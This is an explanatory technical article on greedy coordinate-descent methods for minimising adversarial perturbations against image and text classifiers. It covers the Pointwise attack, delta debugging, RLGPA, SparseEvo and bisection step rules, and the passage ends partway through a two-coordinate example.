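# Shrinking adversarial examples by greedy coordinate descent: step sizes, acceptance rules, stopping rules and guarantees

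## The problem and the basic procedure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe an image network that recognises a tiger cat but, after slight changes to the pixel values, labels the same picture a bus. The size of the smallest change that causes an error is a common measure of how easily a classifier fails. Greedy coordinate descent is one family of procedures for estimating that size. The search starts from an adversarial example, often one that looks nothing like the original. It then moves the coordinates (pixels, features or words) back toward their original values, one at a time or in small groups, and checks at each step that the classifier still gets the input wrong.

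### Adversarial examples and the adversarial test

A classifier is a function f that gives each input one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of n numbers, its coordinates. In a greyscale image, each coordinate is the brightness of a pixel, usually from 0 to 1. In an email, each coordinate may be 1 if a particular word appears and 0 if it doesn't. Most neural classifiers compute a score for every label and output the one with the highest score.

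For an original input x with label y = f(x), an untargeted adversarial example is a changed input z with any label other than y. A targeted one must receive a particular label t, which the attacker picked beforehand. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, write both conditions as an adversarial test A(z), which equals 1 when f(z) ≠ y in the untargeted case or f(z) = t in the targeted case, and 0 otherwise. Every targeted example also passes the untargeted test, so the smallest targeted change is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one.

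Brendel and colleagues mention other tests: the original class must drop out of the top k predictions, a confidence score must cross a threshold, or, outside computer vision, a word-error rate must reach some level. Coordinate search works with any of these, since it needs only the pass-or-fail result. But none of the tests involves human judgment. A large enough change can turn a handwritten 3 into a genuine 8, which passes the test, so an adversarial example means little without its distance from the original.

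### How large is a change?

The perturbation is the difference δ = z − x, and its support is the set of coordinates in which z differs from x. Four measures of its size are in common use, all of them written as norms:

- L0 is the number of changed coordinates.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

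Here are the four values for a perturbation of a four-pixel image, next to a second one that spreads its change evenly.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The top row is the smaller change under L0 and L1, but the bottom row is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. Which change is smallest therefore depends on the chosen norm, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

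The choice also affects what a single move can achieve. A reset, which returns a coordinate to its original value, lowers L0 by one and L1 by the size of the change it undoes. It lowers L-infinity only if that coordinate's change was larger than every other coordinate's.

Each pixel in a colour image has three channel values, so the L0 size of a change depends on whether pixels or channel values are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its channels change, while Zhou and colleagues count each changed channel value separately. Changing all three channels of ten pixels gives an L0 size of 10 under the first convention and 30 under the second.

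### The minimal perturbation, and why every result is an upper bound

With a distance D fixed, usually one of the four norms of z − x, the task is a constrained minimisation:

> minimise D(x, z) over all valid inputs z, subject to A(z) = 1.

"Valid" means that each coordinate stays in its permitted range, for instance between 0 and 1. The difference between x and a solution z is the minimal perturbation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls the L2 size of this perturbation the robustness of the classifier at x. It defines the robustness of the whole classifier as the average, over the data, of this size divided by the length of x. For a linear two-class classifier with weights w and offset b, the robustness at x is the distance from x to the separating plane, which is |w·x + b| divided by the Euclidean length of w. Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such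 formula, so people search for small perturbations instead.

Many attacks address an easier problem, which is to find any perturbation within a preset budget that causes an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes these fixed-budget attacks from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that works. Coordinate search is a minimum-norm attack. Its output is more informative than that of a fixed-budget attack, because an adversarial example of size 0.5 shows that the classifier fails at every budget of 0.5 or more.

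Any z that passes the test proves only that the true minimum distance is at most D(x, z). A search that ends at 0.5 may have found the minimum or missed an example at 0.1, so it does not show that no adversarial example exists below 0.5. Carlini and Wagner note that attacks give upper bounds on robustness, while lower bounds require proofs, which are much harder to obtain in practice.

Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks then found adversarial examples for every image tested, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed because of their own weaknesses.

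*A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) provides a milder example. It compares three solvers on the same network, using 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The perturbations they found changed about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average. Someone who ran only the weakest solver would have overestimated the network's resistance by a factor of more than two and a half, and even 11 is only an upper bound on the average minimum. To address this problem, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran many different attacks and kept the smallest perturbation for each image, which gives a tighter upper bound but not necessarily the minimum.

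### Coordinate descent and the two meanings of "greedy"

Coordinate descent is a general method for minimising a function of many variables. In *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms*, Shi, Tu and colleagues (2016) describe it as choosing one variable, adjusting it while holding the others fixed, and repeating until a stopping condition holds. The choice can be cyclic (1, 2, 3 and so on), random, or greedy. Block coordinate descent adjusts a group of variables at a time.

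When shrinking an adversarial example, the function to minimize is just the distance to the original input x, which is easy to reduce along a given coordinate by moving that coordinate toward its original value. All the difficulty comes from the constraint that the classifier must keep making the error, since it may stop doing so at any point along the way. In other uses of coordinate descent, the function is usually the hard part.

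"Greedy" has two meanings. In the optimisation literature it normally means best improvement, where the method compares the available coordinates and takes the one expected to give the greatest descent. The attack literature also uses it for first improvement, where the method tries coordinates in some order and keeps any move that helps. Schott and colleagues mean first improvement when they say that their attack "greedily minimizes" the L0 norm.

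First improvement and best improvement differ in how many queries they need, where a query is one evaluation of the classifier. Suppose 500 pixels differ from the original. First improvement uses one query for each attempted reset, while best improvement may have to test all 500 pixels before it commits to one. For L0, the extra queries bring no immediate benefit, because every successful reset lowers the count by exactly one. For L2, comparing resets makes sense, and it may not need all 500 queries, because the searcher knows δ and can try the largest changes first, stopping at the first success.

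Theory offers some support for best improvement, but under conditions that do not hold here. An earlier analysis by Nesterov suggested that picking coordinates at random does as well as picking the best one. *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection* (2015) shows with a sharper analysis that the best-coordinate rule matches random choice on a restricted class of functions and otherwise beats it, sometimes by a wide margin. The proof assumes a smooth and strongly convex function, but an adversarial test that jumps between 0 and 1 is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

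### Gradients, scores and hard labels

How well a searcher can choose its moves depends on how much of the classifier it can see.

With gradient access, the searcher can compute how each coordinate affects each class score, and so rank all the coordinates at once. This normally requires access to the model's internals, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks with such access as white-box. With score access, the searcher sees the confidence values for each input it submits but not the internals. It can tell a reset that barely changed the scores from one that nearly corrected the misclassification.

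Under hard-label access, as described in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the attacker sees only the top label for each query and has no access to the model's architecture, parameters, gradients or output probabilities. The attacker therefore can't distinguish between two successful resets, even if one of them used up nearly all the slack.

Brendel and colleagues argue for working under this restriction anyway, because deployed systems rarely expose their scores and defences that hide or distort gradients have much less effect on a search that never uses gradients. The basic coordinate procedure needs only hard labels, though it can use richer information to decide what to try next.

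### The generic loop

Nearly all the procedures in the family fit one template.

```
z ← an input with A(z) = 1                        [1: starting example]
repeat
    G ← one or more coordinates where z differs from x

[2: coordinate or group]
    z' ← copy of z with the coordinates in G moved toward x

[3: step]
    if A(z') = 1 and any further conditions hold  [4: acceptance rule]
        z ← z'
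until no more progress, or no more queries        [5: stopping rule]
return z
```

The bracketed numbers mark five choices that the template leaves open. The starting example can be random noise that happens to fool the classifier, a real input from another class, or the output of a different attack. G can be a single pixel or a block of hundreds. The step can be a full reset or only part of the way back. The simplest acceptance rule is the adversarial test alone. The simplest stopping rule is to stop after a pass, meaning one round in which the search tries every changed coordinate once, that accepts no step.

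Under that simple rule, z is always adversarial and its distance from x never grows, so a user can stop the loop at any time and still have a valid upper bound on the smallest adversarial distance. Each rejected move leaves z unchanged but still uses a query. Trying every coordinate once, one at a time, takes 784 queries for a 28 × 28 MNIST digit and 268,203 for a 299 × 299 image with three colour channels, the input size of the Inception network that Carlini and Wagner attacked.

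In a toy example of the loop, inputs have three yes-or-no features, x = (0, 0, 0), and the test is A(z) = 1 whenever 4z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ is at least 4. The loop starts from z = (1, 1, 1), where the sum is 8, and uses full resets.

If the search tries the coordinates in the order 1, 2, 3, resetting the first leaves a sum of 4, which passes. Resetting either of the others would then leave 2, which fails, so the search ends at (0, 1, 1) with two changes. In the order 2, 3, 1, the sum falls to 6, then to 4, and only the last reset fails. The search then ends at (1, 0, 0) with one change, which is the minimum because x itself does not pass.

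Both runs followed the rules, and both results are correct upper bounds. The point (0, 1, 1) is a stuck point, an adversarial example that no allowed single-coordinate move can bring closer to x while keeping it adversarial. We could not have predicted this from hard labels alone, because at the start all three resets pass and reduce the distance equally. With scores, we could have seen that resetting the first coordinate uses up twice as much of the sum as resetting either of the others.

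### Hard constraint or penalty

The loop accepts a change only if the new point is still adversarial and is closer to the original input. It needs only a yes-or-no test of whether a point is adversarial, and every point it accepts is a usable answer.

The alternative is to minimise a penalised objective, D(x, z) + c·ℓ(z), where ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier makes the desired error and c is a positive weight. This suits gradient methods, but if c is too small the result may not be adversarial, and if c is too large it may be farther from x than necessary.

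Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) stated the hard-constraint problem for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but solved a penalised version because the constraint was difficult to handle directly. Carlini and Wagner did the same. Coordinate search avoids this difficulty by staying inside the adversarial region, but it needs a starting point there.

### From spam filters to pixels

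The idea predates attacks on deep networks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can learn only whether a filter blocks a given message. Their algorithm undoes word changes one at a time as long as the message still gets through.

Early work on image networks relied mostly on gradients, but some of it also undid changes. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack repeatedly uses gradients to find pixels with little effect on the output and removes them from the set it may change. This leaves what they call a "minimal (but possibly not minimum)" subset. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues again used hard labels and a large starting perturbation, although it moves all pixels together in random directions. In 2018 Schott and colleagues combined hard labels with single-pixel resets in their Pointwise attack, whose reference implementation is in the Python toolbox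 *Foolbox* (2017). Despite its similar name, the "greedy coordinate gradient" method for language-model prompts searches for adversarial text rather than shrinking it.

In current work, Zhou and colleagues treat the reset problem as choosing which of the starting example's changes to keep. The aim is to keep as few as possible while still passing the test and staying within a query budget. With 100 changed coordinates, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. Even the smallest subset that passes may be larger than the true minimum, because resets never try new values for the coordinates that remain. Their method keeps the old test-and-reset step but trains a reinforcement-learning agent to decide, as the search proceeds, how to order the remaining coordinates and how large to make the groups. Large groups save queries early on, when many changes are superfluous, but fail more often as fewer changes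 remain.

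## Which coordinates to reset, in what order and in what groups

The generic loop leaves open which coordinates to try first and how many to reset at once. Schott and colleagues' Pointwise attack uses the simplest option, resetting one pixel at a time in no particular order. Later methods sort the pixels, reset them in groups, or do both. These choices affect the number of queries and can change where the search ends.

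### The reset phase of the Pointwise attack

The attack first adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or fully white, until the classifier gets the image wrong. It then visits each noisy pixel in turn:

1. Give the pixel its clean value and leave all other pixels as they are.
2. Query the classifier.
3. If the image is still adversarial, keep the reset. Otherwise, put the noisy value back.

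The attack makes repeated passes over the pixels that are still noisy and stops when no reset succeeds. Every pixel in the result has either its clean value or its noisy value, so the perturbed pixels are a subset of those the noise changed. If the noise missed the few pixels that matter most, no order of resets can add them to the perturbation.

Implementations differ in the details. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* (2019), part of a security toolbox from Huawei, tries resetting pixels in random order and starts again with a new order after every successful reset. It starts from salt-and-pepper noise by default but also accepts a starting point from another attack. When full resets stop working, it uses bisection to move the remaining pixels part of the way back toward their original values. The Foolbox documentation covers only this bisection step.

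### A worked example

Suppose that five changes contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 to a score, and that the classifier makes the error as long as the score is at least 5. The contributions total 11, so the search can reset changes worth up to 6. Here is one pass from the largest contribution to the smallest.

| Contribution of the change tried | Score without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | reset |
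| 3 | 4 | kept |
| 2 | 5 | reset |
| 1 | 4 | kept |
| 1 | 4 | kept |

Three changes remain, with contributions 3, 1 and 1. Resetting in ascending order lowers the score to 10, then 9, then 7, and the last two resets fail. This leaves the changes that contribute 4 and 3. No single change contributes as much as 5, so two changes are the minimum. Each pass uses five queries.

The ascending order works best because every reset lowers L0 by one, however much slack it uses. Starting with the resets that use the least slack therefore allows the most resets. This order is always optimal when the contributions are additive, because if the j smallest contributions sum to more than the slack, any other j contributions do too.

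Random order also does well here. Of the 120 possible orders, 106 end with two changes and only 14 with three. All 14 try resetting the 4 and the 2 before either of the 1s, and the 4 before the 3. Once the search ends at (3, 1, 1), more resets can't help, because reaching (4, 3) requires restoring the 4 as well as resetting both 1s.

The best order also depends on the norm. If the five contributions are also the sizes of the changes, (4, 3) has an L2 size of 5 and (3, 1, 1) has an L2 size of about 3.3. Descending order leaves (3, 1, 1), which is worse in L0 but has the smallest L2 size of any subset of the five changes that is still adversarial.

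### Monotone tests and 1-minimal supports

The Pointwise attack would make a second pass in this example, using three more queries after the descending order or two more after the ascending one. All of them would fail, predictably, because the test is monotone, meaning that adding more of the starting changes never undoes the error.

*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020), which explains a method for finding minimal subsets, formally defines a monotone property. Let p(S) be 1 if a property holds for a set S and 0 if it doesn't. The property is monotone if p(∅) = 0 and p(S) ≤ p(T) whenever S is contained in T. Here, S is the set of changes that the search keeps, and p(S) is 1 if the input with those changes is adversarial. The empty set gives the original input, which the classifier gets right, so p(∅) = 0.

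Under a monotone test, one pass always gives a 1-minimal support, meaning that no single further reset succeeds. For any coordinate i in the final support T, the search tried to reset i from a support S that contained T, and kept i because S without i was not adversarial. T without i is a subset of S without i, so by monotonicity it isn't adversarial either.

In fact, no proper subset of T is adversarial, because any such subset leaves out at least one coordinate i and so lies inside T without i. But T may still be larger than the smallest adversarial support, as (3, 1, 1) was.

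Without monotonicity, one pass may leave changes that the search could have reset. Suppose that three changes contribute 2, 5 and −2, again with a threshold of 5. The third change works against the error. The search tries them in that order:

- Resetting the 2 leaves 3, which fails.
- Resetting the 5 leaves 0, which fails.
- Resetting the −2 leaves 7, which succeeds.

Resetting the 2 failed earlier, but after this pass it would leave 5 and succeed, so a second pass finds this reset. Random noise is likely to contain many changes like the −2, because it isn't aligned with the direction of the error.

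Repeating passes until one has no successful resets gives a 1-minimal support under any test, because the last pass has tried resetting each remaining coordinate on its own. Resetting two coordinates together may still succeed. Suppose that an image is adversarial exactly when change c is present and changes a and b are either both present or both absent. Starting from all three changes, every single reset fails, but resetting a and b together succeeds.

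Neural networks are not generally guaranteed to be monotone. In *SegPAR*, a paper on semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), Song, Go and colleagues (2026) describe "reversion failure", in which additional noise returns a misclassified pixel to its original label. A search on a neural network should therefore make the extra pass if the budget allows.

### What the resets cost in queries

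One pass over s changes takes s queries. A procedure that restarts after each successful reset, as MindSpore's code does, can need far more. In the worst case, the only reset that works is the last one tried in each round, so the rounds take s, s − 1, and so on down to 1 query, for a total of s(s + 1)/2.

For larger s, this worst case can occur only if the test isn't monotone. Under a monotone test, a reset that has failed once will always fail, so restarting only repeats resets already known to fail. If k changes remain at the end, each of the s − k successful rounds wastes at most k queries, and the total is at most s + k(s − k) queries.

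Fresh shuffling makes such bad luck rare. If the same k changes are essential from the start and every other reset succeeds, the expected total number of queries is s + k(H − 1), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to 1/(s − k + 1). With s = 500 changes, of which k = 20 are essential, the total is about 615.

Resetting changes in groups can take fewer than s queries. The search puts the changes in a fixed order and looks for the longest run, starting from the first change, that it can reset at once without destroying the error. Under a monotone test, if resetting the first 100 changes destroys the error, so does resetting the first 200. Binary search therefore finds the longest run in about log₂ s queries. The search resets that run, keeps the change right after it, and continues with the rest. Each round identifies one change to keep, so the whole search takes roughly k log₂ s queries.

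| Procedure, for 500 changes of which 20 are essential | Queries |
|---|---|
| Halving, monotone test | about 180 |
| One pass | 500 |
| Restart with fresh shuffles, average | about 615 |
| Restart, worst case under a monotone test | 10,100 |
| Restart, worst case under any test | 125,250 |

The last row ignores the 20 essential changes and gives the general bound for 500.

If the test is monotone, halving ends with exactly the same support as a one-by-one pass in the same order, and it uses fewer queries when few changes are essential. With 500 changes, each halving search takes about nine queries, so beyond roughly 55 essential changes, testing one by one takes fewer queries. If the test isn't monotone, halving still returns an adversarial example, but it may miss resets that would have worked.

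### Delta debugging

Software engineers had met the same problem earlier. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, start from an input that crashes a program and look for a small part of it that still causes the crash. The crash corresponds to the misclassification, and removing a character or a line corresponds to a reset. Their algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

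1. Split the current changes into n groups, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each group alone, with all the others removed. If one still causes the crash, continue with that group and set n back to 2.
3. Otherwise, remove one group at a time and keep the rest. If the crash persists, continue with the rest and n − 1 groups.
4. If nothing works, double n. Stop when every group contains a single change and no removal succeeds.

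The result is 1-minimal, whether or not the test is monotone, because the algorithm, like the Pointwise attack, stops only after it has tried removing each remaining change on its own. Hildebrandt and Zeller settle for 1-minimality because checking full minimality by testing alone could require trying exponentially many subsets.

For s changes, ddmin needs at most s² + 3s tests. If a single change causes the crash and every input containing that change crashes, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ s tests. For 500 changes, these bounds are 251,500 and about 18.

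Which bound matters more depends on how many changes are essential. In one example from the ddmin paper, three of eight changes are needed to cause the failure, and ddmin finds them in 19 different tests. A one-by-one pass would have found the same three in eight tests. On a 755-character C program that crashed a compiler, ddmin cut the input to 188 characters in its first two tests but needed 731 more to reach its final 77. The total is close to the 755 tests of a single pass, but a single pass might not have given a 1-minimal result, because removing one bracket from C code can make the whole program invalid.

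The algorithm also stores test results so that it can reuse them. In its eight-change example, eight of the 27 steps repeat an earlier test. An attack can save queries in the same way if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input.

In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) extended the method to isolate the difference between an input that works and one that fails. For images, this would mean finding two pictures that differ in only a few pixels, one classified correctly and the other incorrectly.

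### Ordering by the size of the change

Without scores or gradients, the search can still sort the coordinates by how far each one has moved and try resetting the smallest changes first. These should contribute least to the error if the classifier is about equally sensitive to every coordinate. When sensitivities differ, this order can be wrong. For example, a pixel that moved by 0.8 where the sensitivity is 0.1 adds about 0.08 to the score, while one that moved by 0.2 where the sensitivity is 2 adds about 0.4. The search would try to reset the second pixel first, even though it contributes more.

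Carlini and Wagner found that, in their L0 attack, choosing which pixels to reset by the size of the change alone left 1.5 times as many pixels changed as their preferred rule, which also takes sensitivity into account.

*Greedy Fool*, a white-box attack by Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), does use smallest-first order successfully. Its first stage starts with the clean image and repeatedly adds the pixels with the largest gradients until the classifier errs. Its second stage goes through the selected pixels from the smallest change to the largest and tries to drop each one. After each drop, it tests the remaining perturbation at a series of strengths and keeps the weakest one that works. If none works, it marks the pixel as necessary.

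In a test on ImageNet photographs, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 10 out of 255, the adding stage alone changed 537 pixels on average, with a median of 188. The dropping stage reduced the average to 427 and the median to 161. So on average, about a fifth of the pixels that the first stage added were unnecessary, even though each had looked like the best choice when it was added.

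The dropping stage helped less when Dong and colleagues also steered the additions toward places where people would be less likely to notice them. In that case, it cut the average from 607 to 552.

Smallest-first probably works here because the first stage moves each selected pixel in proportion to its gradient, so a small change usually means that the classifier is not very sensitive to that pixel. The size of a change has no such relationship to sensitivity when the starting point is salt-and-pepper noise or an image from another class.

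### Ordering by gradient

With gradient access, the search can estimate each contribution directly by multiplying a pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel. Carlini and Wagner build their L0 attack on this product. They begin by allowing changes to every pixel and then repeat these steps:

1. Run their L2 attack, changing only the allowed pixels.
2. Compute the gradient at the adversarial example it finds.
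3. Multiply each pixel's gradient by its change, and remove the pixel with the smallest product from the allowed set.

The removed pixel keeps its original value from then on. The procedure ends when the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. Each run starts from the solution of the previous one to save time.

When a pixel drops out, the L2 attack can adjust the remaining pixels to compensate, whereas Pointwise leaves them at their starting values. Allowing this adjustment also makes the underlying test monotone, because an adversarial example that changes only pixels in a set S is also available in any larger set. In practice, this holds only approximately, since the L2 attack may miss an example that exists.

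The attack's stopping rule is weaker than Pointwise's. The attack stops once it fails to remove the pixel with the smallest product, without trying the others. Its result may therefore not be 1-minimal, although Carlini and Wagner call it minimal.

They compared it with JSMA, an earlier gradient attack that begins with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs. For random target classes, their attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The better of two JSMA versions changed 45 and 58. The attacks also optimise the pixel values differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing pixels from the set rather than adding them.

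The gradient rule resembles the Gauss-Southwell rule from continuous optimisation, which picks the coordinate with the largest gradient. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) adapts the Gauss-Southwell rule to text. At each step, its method selects the words with the largest gradients and then searches for the best replacements for them, so several words can change at once. This method adds changes, whereas a search that removes them should start with the words whose estimated effect is smallest.

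Lei and colleagues also define a set function whose value is the highest target-class score that an attacker can reach by replacing only words in a given set. Adding a word to the set can't lower this maximum, because the attacker can leave the new word unchanged. The function is therefore monotone, for the same reason as the test in Carlini and Wagner's attack. This argument doesn't apply to Pointwise, which either keeps each change at its starting value or removes it.

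### Learning from earlier resets

A hard-label search can't compute gradients, but it does learn from its own failures. If resetting a group of ten pixels destroys the error, at least one of them probably matters, and the search can turn to other pixels first. Zhou and colleagues use this idea in RLGPA, alongside two orderings by size. Their three ways of forming and ordering groups are:

- **Primary:** sort the coordinates from the smallest change to the largest and cut the list into groups.
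- **Safe:** form random groups and try those with the largest average change first.
- **Memory:** try the groups with the best record of earlier resets first.

The memory score of a coordinate is (a + 1)/(a + r + 2), where a is the number of accepted resets that included it and r is the number of rejected ones. A group's score is the average over its members. An accepted coordinate leaves the support permanently, so a is always 0 for the coordinates that remain in it. Their score is therefore 1/2 before any test, 1/3 after one rejection and 1/4 after two. In effect, the search first tries the coordinates with the fewest rejections.

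RLGPA combines these orderings with different group sizes to give seven actions. A trained network chooses among them using a summary of the search so far, which includes the share of changes that remain, the unused budget and the success of recent resets. The network does not take the image as input. Each action tests up to 32 groups at one query per group and keeps the resets that leave the image adversarial. The method then forms new groups from the remaining changes.

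Groups get smaller as fewer changes remain. A standard group contains 0.2% of the remaining changes, a coarse group 0.4% and a fine group 0.1%, all rounded up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channel values, so if all of them differ from the original, a standard group contains at most 7 values, a coarse group 13 and a fine group 4. Once 500 or fewer changes remain, a standard group is a single value.

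The targeted CIFAR-10 tests allow only 2,000 queries, too few to try each of an image's 3,072 values once, so some values have to be grouped.

### Which parts of RLGPA matter

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and ran each version on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Every version had to reach the same target classes from the same starting images within 2,000 queries. The results below are numbers of changed channel values.

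| Version | Median L0 | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.5 | 35.6 |
| Memory ordering only | 28 | 38.2 |
| No memory ordering | 30 | 79.4 |
| Groups fixed at the start | 128 | 336.6 |
| Primary only (smallest change first) | 173 | 235.3 |
| Safe only (largest average change first) | 301 | 344.0 |

Memory ordering alone performs almost as well as the full method. Removing it from the full method raises the median only slightly but more than doubles the mean, so it helps mainly on images where the other orderings perform poorly.

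Fixed groups do badly because a single essential value prevents its whole group from ever being reset. If one of 13 values in a group is essential, the other 12 remain changed even if none of them matters. Regrouping allows those 12 to be tried again with different values.

The two orderings by size do much worse, but these results probably make sorting by size look worse than it is. Each action restarts at the front of the sorted list and tests at most 32 groups. Once every group contains a single value, 32 failures in a row leave the list unchanged, apart from the order of ties, so the next action repeats much the same queries. A full pass from the smallest change to the largest would go on to test the rest of the list. Memory ordering avoids the repetition because each failure moves the tested coordinate further back.

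The measured gains late in the search fit this explanation. When no more than 8% of the initial changes remained, standard-sized groups removed 0.459 values per query with Memory, 0.096 with Safe and 0.038 with Primary. Earlier, when between 8% and 35% remained, coarse Primary groups removed the most values per query, at 1.884. Smallest-first therefore works well while many changes are unnecessary, but the search needs a different order near the end.

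The learned scheduler did not significantly outperform two fixed rules. Always using Memory with standard groups gave a median of 25.5 (p = 0.85 against the full method), and a predetermined schedule gave 30.5 (p = 0.11). Both had slightly lower means than the full method. The scheduler did beat a random choice of actions, and training clearly improved it. On 20 separate images, the median fell from 165 before training to 23 after training on 40 images. But training mostly brought the network up to the level of a good fixed rule, so a practitioner could skip it and use memory ordering with regrouping.

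Group size matters more on larger images. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues measured how many queries the attack needed to reduce the changes to 0.5% of all values. It needed about 11,500 with the standard group size of 0.2% of the remaining changes, 14,500 with groups of 0.1%, and 15,500 with groups of 0.5%. With groups of 1%, it did not reach that level within 20,000 queries.

### Evolving whole masks

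A limitation of all the greedy orderings so far is that a coordinate stays at its original value once it has been reset. The main alternative is SparseEvo, which Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) introduced in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*. It represents each candidate as a binary mask, with a 1 for each starting change it keeps and a 0 for each one it resets. A genetic algorithm then combines masks, alters them at random and keeps the better ones.

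In the five-change example, greedy resetting could end at the mask 01011, which keeps the changes worth 3, 1 and 1. An evolutionary search can reach the better mask 11000, because combining or altering masks can restore the first change. The search still chooses only among the starting changes, so it can't find an adversarial example that needs new pixel values.

Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo needs significantly fewer queries than Pointwise in both untargeted and targeted attacks. Song and colleagues later adapted both methods to semantic segmentation, with about 1,000 queries per image. SparseEvo changed fewer pixels than Pointwise in all ten combinations of network and dataset, and reduced the network's accuracy more in nine of them. Against SegFormer on street scenes, for example, SparseEvo changed 5.3% of the pixels and Pointwise changed 10.5%.

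The advantage disappeared in Zhou and colleagues' untargeted tests on CIFAR-10, where Pointwise had the lower median. Noise that only has to cause some error may contain so many unnecessary changes that simple resets quickly remove most of them. A targeted search usually has to keep a more specific combination of changes, so being able to reverse an earlier reset helps more.

Neither method takes pixel positions into account. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) points out that SparseEvo's binary masks can't define contiguous regions, so they don't suit attacks that must fit inside a patch, such as a sticker on a road sign. Single-pixel resets have the same weakness, because the pixels still perturbed at the end can be scattered anywhere in the image.

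## How far to move each coordinate

Only a full reset of a coordinate lowers L0, because the coordinate counts as changed until it is back at its original value. L1 and L2 also fall when a coordinate moves only part of the way back. If resetting a pixel from 0.9 to its original 0.1 makes the input no longer adversarial, moving it to 0.4 may still keep the input adversarial while cutting the pixel's change from 0.8 to 0.3.

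Most procedures use one or more of these rules, where d is the distance between the current and the original value:

- A full reset moves the coordinate by d and takes one query.
- Bisection repeatedly halves the interval between the two values, at one query per halving.
- A fixed step moves the coordinate by a set amount s, so it may need d/s queries to cover the distance.
- A shrinking step starts large and gets smaller, either after a pass in which every move fails or after every pass.

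### Bisection after the resets

The original Pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues has no bisection phase. In the code from MindSpore, this phase treats each pixel that is still changed after the resets as follows:

1. Try the full reset again.
2. If it fails, test the midpoint between the current value, which passes the adversarial test, and the original value, which does not.
3. If the midpoint passes, it replaces the current value as the adversarial end of the interval. Otherwise, it replaces the other end.
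4. After ten halvings, keep the last value that passed.

Ten halvings reduce the interval to 1/1024 of its length, which is more than an 8-bit image needs. Two grey levels are at most 255 apart, so eight halvings narrow the interval to less than one level, and four are enough for a change of 16 levels. The code always uses ten, plus one query for the reset, so a final round over 20 changed pixels that makes no improvement uses 220 queries.

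The resets should come before bisection, because bisecting a pixel's change moves the image almost exactly to the decision boundary. This uses up nearly all the slack, so resets that would have worked earlier may fail.

MindSpore's code also has a flaw in this phase. After a failed reset, it leaves the pixel at its original value in the working copy used for the next test, so that test may reset several pixels at once. Anyone who reuses the code should return the pixel to the value it had before the failed reset, as the first phase does.

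### When there is more than one crossing

Bisection finds a point where the test result changes. If the result changes only once between the current and the original value, this point is the closest the coordinate can get to its original value. If it changes several times, bisection may find a point that isn't the closest.

Suppose an attack has moved a pixel from 0 to 1, and the image is adversarial when the pixel is between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.6 and 1. The first midpoint, 0.5, fails, so bisection then searches only above 0.5. It ends near 0.6, although 0.1 would have passed, and more halvings only locate 0.6 more precisely.

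Bisection can also, by chance, end at a smaller value than small steps would. If the image is adversarial between 0.8 and 1 and between 0.2 and 0.55, the first midpoint, 0.5, passes and the search ends near 0.2. Small steps down from 1 would have stopped at 0.8, because the next step fails.

Testing evenly spaced values outward from the original is more reliable. In the first example, a scan with a spacing of 0.05 finds 0.1 on the second query. The scan can still miss an adversarial interval narrower than its spacing, and it usually takes more queries than binary search. For an attack that lowers an image's contrast, Foolbox offers both searches, with defaults of 1,000 steps for the linear version and 15 halvings for the binary one.

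Schott and colleagues combine the two in Latent Descent, an attack they designed for their own classifier. It moves the whole image toward the classifier's reconstruction of it as another class, covering 1% of the remaining distance at a time. When the label changes, the attack bisects the last step ten times to locate the crossing. The same idea works for a single pixel. The search scans outward from the original value in, say, 20 steps, then bisects the first interval in which the test result changes. This takes up to 30 queries per pixel, so it makes sense only when few changed pixels remain.

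### A two-coordinate example in L2

Bisection can find the right crossing for each coordinate and still give a poor overall result. Let x = (0, 0), and let z be adversarial when z₁ + z₂ is at least 1. The smallest adversarial perturbation in L2 is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71.

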